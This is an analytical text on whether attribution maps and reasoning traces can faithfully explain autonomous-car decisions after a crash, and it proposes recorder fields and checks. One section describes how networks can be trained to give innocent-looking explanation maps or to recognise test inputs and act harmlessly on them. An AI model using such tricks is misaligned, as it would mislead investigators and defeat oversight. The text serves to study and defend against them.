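Gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion all start from a chosen output, f, and a map for one output can't be converted into a map for another. If a car stores maps only for its braking command, investigators can't use them to explain its pedestrian score. Each additional output needs another backward pass and another set of maps, so the recorder's designers have to guess which outputs an investigator will want.

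A recorder is more useful if it computes attributions for a fixed set of numbers at every frame, whatever the car is doing, such as the planned speed one second ahead and the highest pedestrian score in the car's path. If it computes them only for the braking command when the car brakes, its first map in the imagined crash comes at 1.92 seconds, when the car is 11 m from the pedestrian and past the last safe braking point. That misses the disputed period, the 1.76 seconds before that point, when the car did nothing unusual. If attributions are recomputed after the crash, the analyst can choose which numbers to explain after reading the rest of the log.

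### Why did it not brake?

When a car brakes, its braking score rises, and an analyst can divide the rise among the objects in view. If the car holds its speed instead, the score stays close to its resting value. If the baseline also produces no braking, the integrated gradients must then add up to about zero, by completeness. This could mean that nothing in the image mattered, or that the pedestrian raised the score while a green traffic light lowered it by the same amount. In the second case, a signed map would show both effects, but Grad-CAM would leave out the traffic light.

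A cut-off can reduce an object's attribution to zero even when the network detected the object. Suppose the braking score is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), so the car brakes only when the total evidence exceeds 1.5, and poor light reduces the evidence for the pedestrian (x₁) and the bicycle (x₂) to 0.6 each. The total is 1.2 and the car does not brake. The gradient is 0, hiding either or both objects changes nothing, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline are also 0. All three methods give the pedestrian the same score as they would for a network that cannot detect pedestrians. If the analyst instead explains the sum before the cut-off, occlusion and integrated gradients both give the pedestrian 0.6, which shows that the network registered the pedestrian but the total evidence fell short of the threshold. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the attribution was computed for the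 raw score or the final command.

Answering the question also means working out what would have had to be different for the car to brake. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents methods for finding such differences. They alter an image as little as possible until the model changes its decision, for instance until it judges that the car can move into the left lane. In one test, the classifier had a hidden flaw that let obstacles on both sides of the road influence its judgement of whether the car could turn right. Of the 20 people who saw altered images, 65% discovered the flaw, while none of the 20 who saw no altered images did. For the imagined crash, an altered image that makes the car brake might show the pedestrian without the bicycle, which would support the missed-pedestrian account. It might instead show the pedestrian a metre further into the road, which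 would fit the no-crossing account better.

### More sensors, memory and a planned path

Most of these methods were developed on single photographs, but a driving model usually has several cameras with overlapping views. If the same pedestrian appears in two views, hiding one copy may change nothing because the other is enough, as with the pedestrian and the bicycle in the example. The analyst has to hide the pedestrian in every view at once. The maps from different cameras also need a common scale. VisualBackProp stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, so a camera that barely affected the plan would look as important as the one that determined it.

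Lidar adds another redundant view, but a pedestrian is hard to remove from a lidar scan. The scan is a list of points, and deleting the ones that landed on the pedestrian leaves a person-shaped gap. On an empty road, the laser pulses would have travelled on and hit the tarmac or a wall. The network's training data may not have included such gaps, so its response to one is little evidence of how it would respond to a clear road. The analyst has to fill in plausible background points, and another analyst might fill them in differently.

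The decision also depends on memory of earlier frames, so an attribution over the current images accounts for only part of it. At ten frames a second, about 19 frames pass between the pedestrian's appearance and the start of braking. With eight cameras, tracing the plan back through all those frames takes 152 maps per decision. Treating the memory as one more input with its own score takes less computation. That score would show how much the plan depended on the past, but not which parts of the past mattered.

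When the output is a planned path, the distance measure that Yang and colleagues used does not distinguish slowing down from swerving. It suits a general search for what a plan depends on. For the imagined crash, it would be more useful to score each part of the image by its effect on the planned speed one second ahead, because the sign of the score would show whether that part made the car plan to go faster or slower.

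### A usable log entry

A heat map saved as a picture is nearly worthless as a record, because the colours don't reveal which output it explains or what the analyst compared the image with. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research that reports attributions, and much of it carries over to a vehicle log. An entry for one frame of the imagined crash could look like this:

| Field | Example |
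|---|---|
| Time and image | 14:03:27.400, front camera, frame 48,212 |
| Model version | Software build number and a checksum of the network's weights |
| Explained output | Planned speed one second ahead, before any limit; value 12.4 m/s |
| Method | Integrated gradients, straight path, 50 steps |
| Baseline | Blurred copies of all eight images; output at baseline 12.5 m/s |
| Map resolution | 64 × 36 cells, signed, one byte each, with a scale factor |
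| Check | Scores across all cameras add up to −0.097; expected −0.1 |

The checksum, a short code calculated from the file, lets an analyst confirm that a stored copy of the model is the one the car was running. One byte can hold only 256 levels, so without the scale factor the map would lose its absolute size and could not be compared with maps from other frames. The last row is the completeness check, which can be computed from the other values in the log. Sarpong and Commey also want a record of any clipping, smoothing or thresholding before display, since these steps can remove weak or negative scores. From the numbers here, an investigator would learn that the whole scene had lowered the planned speed by only 0.1 m/s. These numbers do not establish whether the scores are faithful to what the network used.

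### Storage and computing time

Eight cameras at ten frames a second produce 8 × 10 × 14 = 1,120 images in the 14 seconds that the 2026 UN rules call for, and each explained output needs one map per image. At 64 × 36 one-byte cells, a map takes 2,304 bytes and the full set about 2.6 MB. At 1920 × 1080, the set takes 2.3 GB. The uncompressed colour images would fill about 7 GB, so the coarse maps add less than 0.1% to the storage. An hour of continuous coarse maps takes about 660 MB, so a company could keep them for near misses as well as crashes.

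The coarse map loses detail because each cell covers 30 × 30 pixels. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide is about three cells high and less than one cell wide at 35 m, and seven cells high and two wide at 13 m. The map could show that the plan depended on something at the pedestrian's position, but at long range it could hardly separate the person from the bicycle.

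Computing time is the tighter limit for a moving car.

| Method | Work per frame for one explained output | Map depends on the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | About the same | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | Yes |
| Occlusion | One forward pass for each hidden patch | Yes |
| Attention rollout | Some matrix products after the normal forward pass | No |
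| VisualBackProp | Less than one extra forward pass | No |

Suppose a forward and a backward pass through a model with eight cameras take 30 milliseconds, 10 of them for the forward pass. A gradient for all eight cameras needs one pass of each kind, so it can be computed in the 100 milliseconds between frames. Integrated gradients with 50 steps take 1.5 seconds, 15 times that interval. For the full 14-second recording of 140 frames, gradients take 4.2 seconds and integrated gradients take 3.5 minutes. Hiding each cell of a 64 × 36 grid in each camera's image, one at a time, needs 18,432 forward passes per frame, or about seven hours for the recording.

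A seven-hour computation is practical in a crash laboratory but not on the road. It therefore makes sense for the car to record only maps that need little computation, if it records any, and for the analyst to compute the more demanding ones later from stored images. Even a simple gradient could be difficult to compute on board, because driving software may support only forward passes. After a crash, the analyst can use the recorded maps to check the rerun. If the same method produces different maps, the rerun has not reproduced what happened in the car.

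### Proposals for an explanation recorder

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses the "ethical black box", which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed as a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. Along with other relevant data, it would store the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that checks actions against ethical rules, so that investigators could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. The paper calls for a single mandatory standard for driverless cars. Investigators could plausibly find an exact reason if the governor's states were readable by people. An end-to-end driving model has no such states, so they would need an attribution or something like it to interpret a log of the model's internal numbers.

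*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the ethical black box into a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions, for use after accidents and near misses. The draft covers social robots, not cars, and the module records decisions but not scores for what influenced them.

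Work on vehicles has tended to focus on protecting the record. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) notes that when a car's only recorder fails or is damaged, nobody can restore or verify the data. It proposes that a group of participants agree on each accident event and store it in a tamper-resistant form. The proposal covers events rather than attributions, though the same protection would suit both. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe algorithms that use data from the stages of a driving system to explain to an end user what the car did and what it would have done otherwise. These could run on a log after a crash if the log held the right data. The same paper warns that worries about ethical risks and legal consequences may provoke resistance to recording.

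In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues called event data recorders crucial to explanations, but found that only a handful of studies tried to explain a whole system such as a self-driving car instead of a single network. The components of an explanation recorder now exist separately. VisualBackProp runs fast enough to use while driving, the checklist from Sarpong and Commey supplies most of the fields, and coarse maps fit easily into a vehicle's memory. None of the projects described here combined these components into a recorder that stored attributions aboard a car on the road, though a company may have built one for its own debugging without publishing it.

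## Whether an attribution shows what the network used

An attribution is faithful if it shows what the network used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose a heat map from a crash highlights the pedestrian just as the car begins to brake. The map is plausible because a human driver would also have braked for the pedestrian, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian's pixels changed the braking command.

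Crash investigators need faithful maps, and a map's plausibility is an especially poor guide to its faithfulness. A car may crash because its network relied on a shadow or a poster, and a faithful map of that decision would look wrong. An investigator who trusted only sensible-looking maps would discard the one that showed the fault. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes faithfulness as a property of an explanation and a model together, so a method that gives faithful maps for one company's network may not do so for another's, or for the next software version.

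Researchers sometimes shift from discussing faithfulness to discussing trust, though passengers can trust an attribution map that doesn't show what the network used. Atakishiyev and colleagues call the faithfulness of explanations "of paramount importance", but the study they turn to next measured how much passengers trusted the car and how safe they felt in it.

### Maps that match where people look

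In *Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents*, Karim, Li and Qin (2022) measured plausibility with an eye tracker. They trained a network to predict from dashcam video whether a crash was about to happen, and used Grad-CAM to draw a heat map for each prediction. Twelve volunteers watched 100 five-second clips, half of them containing a crash, while the tracker recorded about 720,000 gaze points.

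The team compared the maps with the gaze points using a measure called normalised scanpath saliency. Software rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the pixels where people looked. A score of 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM scored 1.23 on the crash clips, so the map was 1.23 standard deviations brighter than its average where people looked. It scored 0.50 on clips without a crash. Eigen-CAM, a related method, scored 0.10 on the crash clips.

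The score of 1.23 does not show that the network used the cars people were looking at. Karim and colleagues say the maps highlight pixels that "causally affect" the model's decisions, but they did not remove or alter any pixels to see whether the prediction changed. Drivers mostly watch the road ahead, so a fixed bright patch in the middle of every frame might also score above zero. A low score could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network used different parts of the image than people do. Karim and colleagues warn that gaze is an imperfect reference, because a person looks at one spot at a time and a network can use many at once.

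*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) has the same ambiguity. It includes driving scenes in which the model's attention map misses an important cue, and leaves open whether the model also missed the cue or used it without the map showing this.

Judging attribution maps by eye is still common. *TuringPAI* uses integrated gradients to compare two versions of a driving model, and finds that the more efficient version's maps tend to be more concentrated on key objects and less on sky, buildings and vegetation. The paper presents this as a qualitative difference, which is fair. Showing that either version used those objects to drive would take a different kind of experiment.

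### Early tests on driving networks

In that kind of experiment, researchers change the image and observe the output. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, tried it on PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steers using a single front camera. They computed a VisualBackProp map, marked every pixel above a threshold and widened the marked regions by 30 pixels. Then they shifted those regions sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. For comparison, they shifted only the background, and then the whole image.

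Across 200 images, moving the highlighted regions produced a median change in steering almost as large as moving the whole image did, and the change was proportional to the shift. Moving the background had a much smaller effect.

This is evidence of faithfulness because it is based on the network's output, but it is weaker evidence for a single crash. A median over 200 images can hide many where the map was wrong, and an investigator has one crash to explain. The team settled on 30 pixels by trial, and wider regions make the test easier to pass. The team was also testing its own method, and it did not try a crude alternative, such as moving everything that an ordinary edge detector picks out.

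Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, found attention to be a less reliable guide to what the network used. Their steering network had a built-in attention layer, which weighted 200 positions in each image before passing them on. Kim and Canny grouped the heavily weighted positions into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On one set of driving video 62% of the blobs had no real effect, and on another 58%. They reasonably explain that the attention layer has to pass along anything that might matter, such as a bush where a road sign often stands, and that later layers determine whether it does.

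Their filter produces simpler and more accurate maps, but it has two gaps that matter after a crash. It blacks out one blob at a time, so it misses cues that can substitute for each other, like the pedestrian and the bicycle in the earlier two-part example. It also keeps a region only if hiding that region makes the steering less accurate. If a poster caused the car to steer wrongly, hiding the poster would improve the steering, so the filter would remove the poster from the map.

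*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attribution maps can predict failures. The team ran a steering network similar to PilotNet in a driving simulator and collected 349 occasions on which the car left the track. About two-thirds resulted from faults the team had deliberately put into the network, and others from snow, fog or darkness. For every frame, their tool computed a gradient map averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image, reduced it to one number, and raised an alarm when that number was unusual for normal driving.

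One of the best versions of the gradient-map tool caught 98% of failures three seconds ahead, though only 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an older tool that uses only the camera images, caught 75%, and 27% of its alarms were correct. The gradient maps therefore contain information about coming failures that is harder to get from the images alone.

But that version of the tool averages the change from one map to the next over all pixels, which discards the information about where the map was bright. It could work just as well if the bright spots were in the wrong places. The same reservation applies to the work of Yang, Liu and colleagues, who used statistics of their maps to predict bad plans. They criticize *ThirdEye* because attention may not faithfully reflect what the network used, but the objection doesn't quite fit, since what Stocco and colleagues call attention maps are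 gradients, not attention weights.

### Tests on current driving models

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested attention weights in PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images. This let them remove an object cleanly by deleting it from the list. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted one object at a time, ran the model again and compared the plans. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. Then they checked whether the attention weights picked out the same objects.

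| Scene | Relevant object found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Flagged object was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

These are the best figures for attention summed over all layers, but they overstate its performance because the last column uses a stricter cut-off than the others, and no single setting achieves both the last column's figures and the rest. The 98.3% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the only object that can matter on a straight single-lane road is usually the vehicle ahead, and attention tends to settle there whether or not that vehicle matters. In one intersection scene, the weights highlighted a car driving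 away but not one crossing the planned path.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set the thresholds because just reordering the objects in the list can shift the model's planned speed by up to about 2.0 m/s, so they could not count smaller effects as real. Some of the objects that attention "wrongly" flagged may have had a real influence below that level. For the imagined crash, 2.0 m/s would be 16% of the car's speed.

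In other models, attention can be a better guide to what the network used. *VLG-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that places 99.94% of the relevant attention on a grid of features from its cameras. Its developers replaced selected features with the average for the same camera, in every layer, and recomputed the trajectories. The plans depended on a small set of grid cells along the driving path. The attention maps alone could not have shown that attention was a reasonable guide here and a poor one in PlanT 2.0.

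Researchers have also run removal tests on attribution methods built for planners. Yang, Liu and colleagues scored theirs by deletion and insertion. In deletion, software hides patches of the image from highest score to lowest and tracks how quickly the plan degrades. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the patches back. On the planner BridgeAD, their method got a deletion score of 0.210, where lower is better, against 0.424 for RISE, which uses random masks as D-RISE does. An exhaustive search called EAGLE scored 0.151 but took 1,289 seconds per scene, against 268 for their method.

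These scores are somewhat circular because the method selects patches by how far hiding them moves the plan, and the test then hides those patches and measures how far the plan moves. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of this problem in auditing finished planners for reliance on objects that could not physically matter, such as something far off the road. The obvious test of a repair is to delete those objects and check whether the plan stays the same, but the test deletes nothing if the repair has already removed them. A crude repair that masked every object below the cut-off scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner tried, and would have done so even if the cut-off had been wrong. *CADET* replaced this test with ones whose targets are chosen independently.

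In Guo and colleagues' audit of the planner SparseDrive, objects that could matter moved the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as objects that could not. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as strongly as a genuine hazard did. A planner with a good average may still have crashed in one of those frames. Guo and colleagues also stress that influence alone does not separate a proper reason from an accidental one. A faithful attribution map can only show that the planner relied on a roadside object, so someone still has to judge whether it should have.

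Two further studies show what a faithful heat map would have to look like, though neither tested one. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took six publicly released driving models and painted the pedestrian out of real street images. Separately, they re-lit the same images to look like night, which should not change a correct plan. In 77% to 96% of the scenes, depending on the model, changing the lighting shifted the plan at least as much as removing the pedestrian did. The team also picked out 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of them. Including the pedestrian in the image produced genuine avoidance in 15 of those cases.

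The test conditions make the result less damning. Most of the images came from a stationary car, so the team created most of the 787 cases by giving the models a false speed of 4 or 8 m/s. No model drove the car, and one of the six had trained only in simulation. Still, a heat map from one of these models that highlighted a pedestrian would often look plausible but be wrong about what the model used.

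*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested a driving model that combines vision and language. Adding noise to the camera images, or swapping in a contradictory scene, barely changed the model's driving scores, and the paper calls the model's planning "effectively visually inert". A heat map for such a model would still have a brightest spot if the software stretched the attribution scores to fill the colour scale.

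### Maps of networks that know nothing

Doubts about heat maps began outside driving. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a good map looks like. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. The randomised network can't recognise anything, so a map of what it uses should change. In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

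Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that passes back only positive signals, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which is why they looked convincing. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from integrated gradients fell in between, keeping the object's visible outline partly because the formula includes the pixel values.

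Randomisation became a common check for new methods, but it also drew criticism. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures came from the choice of task, since an object that fills the picture will dominate almost any map. A method can also pass the check and still be wrong. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites follow-up work on driving in which Grad-CAM, which had passed the check, sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy never used.

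A later study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to an investigator's position. The team trained networks to rely on cues planted in the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations mostly did not, and they did worst with cues such as a blurred background, which has no particular place in the image for a map to highlight. The maps also pointed to planted cues in networks that did not use them.

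Low sun, a wet lens or haze would be hard to find for the same reason. Tests that change the image work better for unknown cues. In the experiment where altered images helped 65% of people discover a hidden flaw, Zablocki reports 100% for a newer tool. The tool collects many altered images, describes the differences in words and tests each suspected cause by editing images again.

### Methods that disagree

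*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on the same models and inputs. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature had pushed the output up or down. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no principled way to settle such conflicts and relied on habits, such as preferring a favourite method.

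Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced much of the disagreement between attribution methods to differences in how they approximate the network. Many methods amount to fitting a simple model to the network around one input, but they differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the fit. No method can be best for every choice of neighbourhood. Disagreement is therefore not necessarily a sign of error, but whoever picks the method also decides which question about the network to answer.

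The choice of attribution method also affects results for driving models. In PlanT 2.0, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined the same attention weights in three ways. Summing them found more of the relevant objects, multiplying them through the layers produced fewer false alarms, and using only the last layer was worse in both respects. When Yang, Liu and colleagues replaced their own attribution method with RISE, their average success at ranking colliding plans above safe ones fell from 0.77 to 0.67. For one planner, the change also altered which statistic was the best warning sign.

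After a crash, the danger is that a company could mislead investigators by selecting which attribution map to submit. If an engineer computes maps with five methods and the company submits only the one that highlights the pedestrian most brightly, that map could mislead even if every pixel is calculated correctly.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions have no reliable answer in the scores alone. The theorem applies under these assumptions:

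- The method is complete: its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to bend freely between the baseline and the image. Neural networks easily qualify.
- The analyst wants to know how the output would respond to a change near the actual image, has only the scores, and does not run the model again.

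Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear. For methods with these properties, any rule for reading the scores has a worst case in which it is no more likely to report an effect when there is one than when there isn't.

A single input is enough to see why. Let x be how clearly the pedestrian stands out, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (as in the recorded image), and let f be the planned speed. Model A plans 12.5 m/s at x = 0 and slows steadily to 12.4 m/s at x = 1. Model B also starts at 12.5 and ends at 12.4, but dips to 12.0 at x = 0.5 and climbs back. Integrated gradients give the pedestrian the same score in both models:

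f(1) − f(0) = 12.4 − 12.5 = −0.1 m/s

If the pedestrian had stood out slightly more, model A would have planned to go slower and model B faster. An analyst who has only the −0.1 can't tell whether the car would have planned to go slower or faster. This follows from completeness, because the score depends on the two ends of the curve, while the effect of a slight change depends on the slope at one end. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

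The theorem shows that such scores cannot guarantee how the car would have behaved in a slightly different scene, or whether a cue was spurious. It does not prove that every map is wrong, because it describes the worst model in the family, and the scores may be much more reliable for a trained driving network. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which are not complete, but these methods have the other weaknesses described above. The −0.1 still describes how the plan for this image differs from the plan for the baseline.

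Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant input changed. They show that this simple approach can outperform more elaborate attribution methods.

### Training a network to give innocent-looking maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that a network can be deliberately trained to produce misleading attribution maps. They took standard image classifiers and trained them a little longer with an extra penalty, which pushed the heat maps towards a pattern the team had chosen. The classifiers kept nearly all of their accuracy, but their maps now highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. The manipulation also worked on images the networks had not trained on, and often carried over to explanation methods the team had not targeted.

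*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is so easy. Gradients measure a network's slopes in every direction, including those that lead away from real photographs, which make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements. Someone can change the slopes in those directions almost at will while keeping the network's outputs on real photographs fixed.

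Suppose a car's braking score depends only on x₁, a patch of a roadside poster. Two neighbouring patches on a pedestrian's coat, x₂ and x₃, always have the same brightness in real images. The maker changes the formula from f = x₁ to

f = x₁ + 10(x₂ − x₃)

The new term is zero in every real image, so the car brakes exactly as before. But the gradient is 1 for the poster and 10 and −10 for the pedestrian's coat. A map coloured by the gradient's absolute size shows the pedestrian ten times as bright as the poster, even though pedestrians have no effect on the car's braking.

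Hiding the whole coat behind a grey patch would expose this trick, because x₂ and x₃ would still be equal and the braking would not change. But a driving network could in principle learn to recognise grey patches and so pass this check too. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that recognised the artificial inputs those two methods rely on. The models made biased decisions on real data and harmless ones on inputs that looked artificial.

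There is no public evidence that a carmaker has done any of this. It is still a concern because the carmaker trains the network, chooses the explanation method and its baseline, builds the recorder, and, after a crash, has money at stake in what the map shows. A carmaker could also do this without intending to deceive anyone. A team that rewards its network for maps resembling human gaze, to reassure passengers, applies the same kind of training pressure as Heo and colleagues did.

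### What can be said for attributions

Zablocki, who works on explaining driving models, gives input attribution a "No" for faithfulness in a summary table. The evidence doesn't support so harsh a rating, and an earlier slide in the same talk has the milder "not always faithful", citing the 2018 randomisation tests. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed those tests, which shows only that their maps depend on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed even this minimal requirement, so an investigator can immediately rule out methods like it.

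A stronger reply is that a crash laboratory could test the attribution method on the exact software version that was driving, rather than rely on the method's general reputation. *VLG-Drive* reports a similar check of attention maps on its own model, which the maps passed. The general results would then help the laboratory decide which problems to test for. This isn't possible if the company has deleted the model or refuses to hand it over, and it doesn't fully solve the problem of a network trained to recognise tests.

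Defenders can also narrow the question. "Why did the car hit the pedestrian?" is far too broad for a heat map to answer. "Did the pedestrian's presence change the planned speed in the frame taken at 20 m?" concerns one object and one number, and a few reruns of the network can answer it. The answer then comes mostly from the reruns, but the map helps investigators decide where to look, which is useful in a scene with forty objects and eight cameras.

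### Checks before anyone relies on a recorded attribution

No standard sets out what a recorded attribution must pass. The experiments above suggest a demanding but feasible list:

1. Before anyone sees a map, the investigator writes down the frames, the explained output, the method and the baseline. This prevents the company, or the other side, from choosing among maps afterwards.
2. The analyst recomputes the map from the stored images and model, and confirms that it matches the one the car recorded.
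3. The analyst randomises the last layers of a copy of the model and computes the map again. If it looks the same, the method is unsuitable for this network.
4. The analyst makes changes that should not matter, such as a slight change in brightness or in the order of detected objects, and notes how far the explained output moves. Smaller effects than this count as noise.
5. The analyst removes the highlighted object in every camera view and in the preceding frames, filling the gap with realistic background. As a comparison, the analyst removes objects of similar size that the map left dark. Only the first removal should move the output well beyond the noise.
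6. A copy of the model, trained further to rely on a planted cue, should produce maps that reveal the cue. Maps from the original should not.
7. A second method of a different kind goes through the same checks, and the report includes both maps even if they conflict.

Someone other than the carmaker should run these checks, or at least be able to repeat them. The sixth takes the most computation because it requires more training, so a laboratory might reasonably run it once per software version instead of once per crash.

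All but the first need the model, the images or both. If a company keeps only the heat maps, an investigator can check little more than whether the scores add up, and a manipulated network would pass that check.

The fourth check can show whether a score reflects a real effect or noise. In the log entry from the imagined crash, the whole scene lowered the planned speed by 0.1 m/s. Suppose that removing the pedestrian eliminates that entire reduction. If harmless changes in brightness change the planned speed by only 0.02 m/s, the pedestrian had a small but real effect, which makes the missed-pedestrian account doubtful. If they change it by 0.3 m/s, the 0.1 m/s reduction is noise and is consistent with all three accounts.

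## Explanations in words recorded by driving models

Some newer driving models produce the car's path along with a sentence such as "Slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross". Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and produce both language and driving actions. The sentence is a reasoning trace, text that a driving model produces about why it acts as it does. An investigator can read it without choosing an output to explain, a baseline or a colour scale. How much the investigator should trust it depends first on how the software connects the text to the driving.

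### How the words connect to the driving

Some models generate text first and then use it as an input when computing the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. A language model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion and generates a short text trace. A second network, the "action expert", then computes the acceleration and curvature for 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. The text can influence the path, but the action expert also has access to the images and the motion, so it may not use the text.

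Other models produce the text alongside the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OmniDrive, whose planner does not take the reasoning as input. ORION's planner takes in a learned summary from the language model instead of the words.

A separate model can also write the explanation afterwards from a recording. It has no access to the driving network, so it can explain the car's actions only as an outside observer would. Separate models can run live too, so an investigator cannot tell from the timing of the text how it relates to the driving. Atakishiyev and colleagues list LINGO-1, from the British company Wayve, as providing live textual explanations of a car's actions. An investigator would still need to know whether the planner used that text.

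These models are now small enough to run in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge in November 2026. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, the model turns a camera image into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds, and it generates reasoning "only when needed" to save computation in routine driving. Anderson's *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz is adopting the same family of computers to help it reach Level 4, at which a car drives itself within set conditions without a person ready to take over. The partnership also covers Alpamayo software, according to Zurvas's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (2026). No carmaker appears to have announced that its cars on sale store reasoning traces.

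### Where the sentences come from

Alpamayo-R1 was trained on 700,000 video segments of driving, each paired with a written trace explaining the driving decision. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the traces, and people worked on a smaller share. The labellers looked for causes in the two seconds before a decision, then used the next six seconds, including the car's path, to work out what the decision had been. Because nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, the model learned to produce the reason an observer would find plausible.

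*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that after this stage a model can name causes that are not in the scene or give an explanation that contradicts its path. NVIDIA addresses this with reinforcement learning, a further round of training that rewards good outputs. For one reward, a separate AI model grades the trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. For another, software translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking, and awards 1 if they match the behaviour described in the text and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this training improved consistency between text and path by 37%.

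Neither reward measures whether the stated cause influenced the network's decision. If the text is "brake because of the cyclist", the first reward grades the cause against the reference and the image, and the second checks only that the car brakes.

### Changing the words

Manalu and colleagues directly tested whether the trace influences the path in four models. They let each model generate a trace, edited the text, and had the model compute the path again from the same images. In one edit they deleted the trace, and in another they changed its decision, for instance from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. As a control, they paraphrased the trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from that of each edit. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved without a view of the road.

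| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The figures are average shifts along the whole path, and ORION's come from a different set of scenes than the others. Removing the text shifted AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing its meaning did, and text prescribing the opposite manoeuvre shifted ORION's path no more than a paraphrase did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning. It has the same architecture as the released Alpamayo-R1 but also went through reinforcement learning, so training can apparently strengthen the link between text and path.

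The strongest effect, 0.64 m, is 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is not negligible, because removing all vision is a drastic change, but changing "keep speed" to "stop" should have a far larger effect. At 45 km/h, a car that keeps its speed covers 75 m in six seconds, while one that brakes as hard as the car in the imagined crash stops within 13 m. Some of the edits concerned small sideways movements, and the average does not show how often changing the words to "stop" would have stopped the car.

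In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 several reasoning traces that called for incompatible behaviour in the same scene. The model's path did not change, though one scene is a very small test.

Text may describe a path accurately without having much influence on it. When AutoVLA's trace included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, although rewriting the decision had little effect on the path. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly below the half expected by chance. This may be partly because Manalu and colleagues measured where the path ended. Alpamayo's decisions include nudges, which NVIDIA defines as temporary shifts, so a car that nudged left as described could be back in the middle of its lane by the end.

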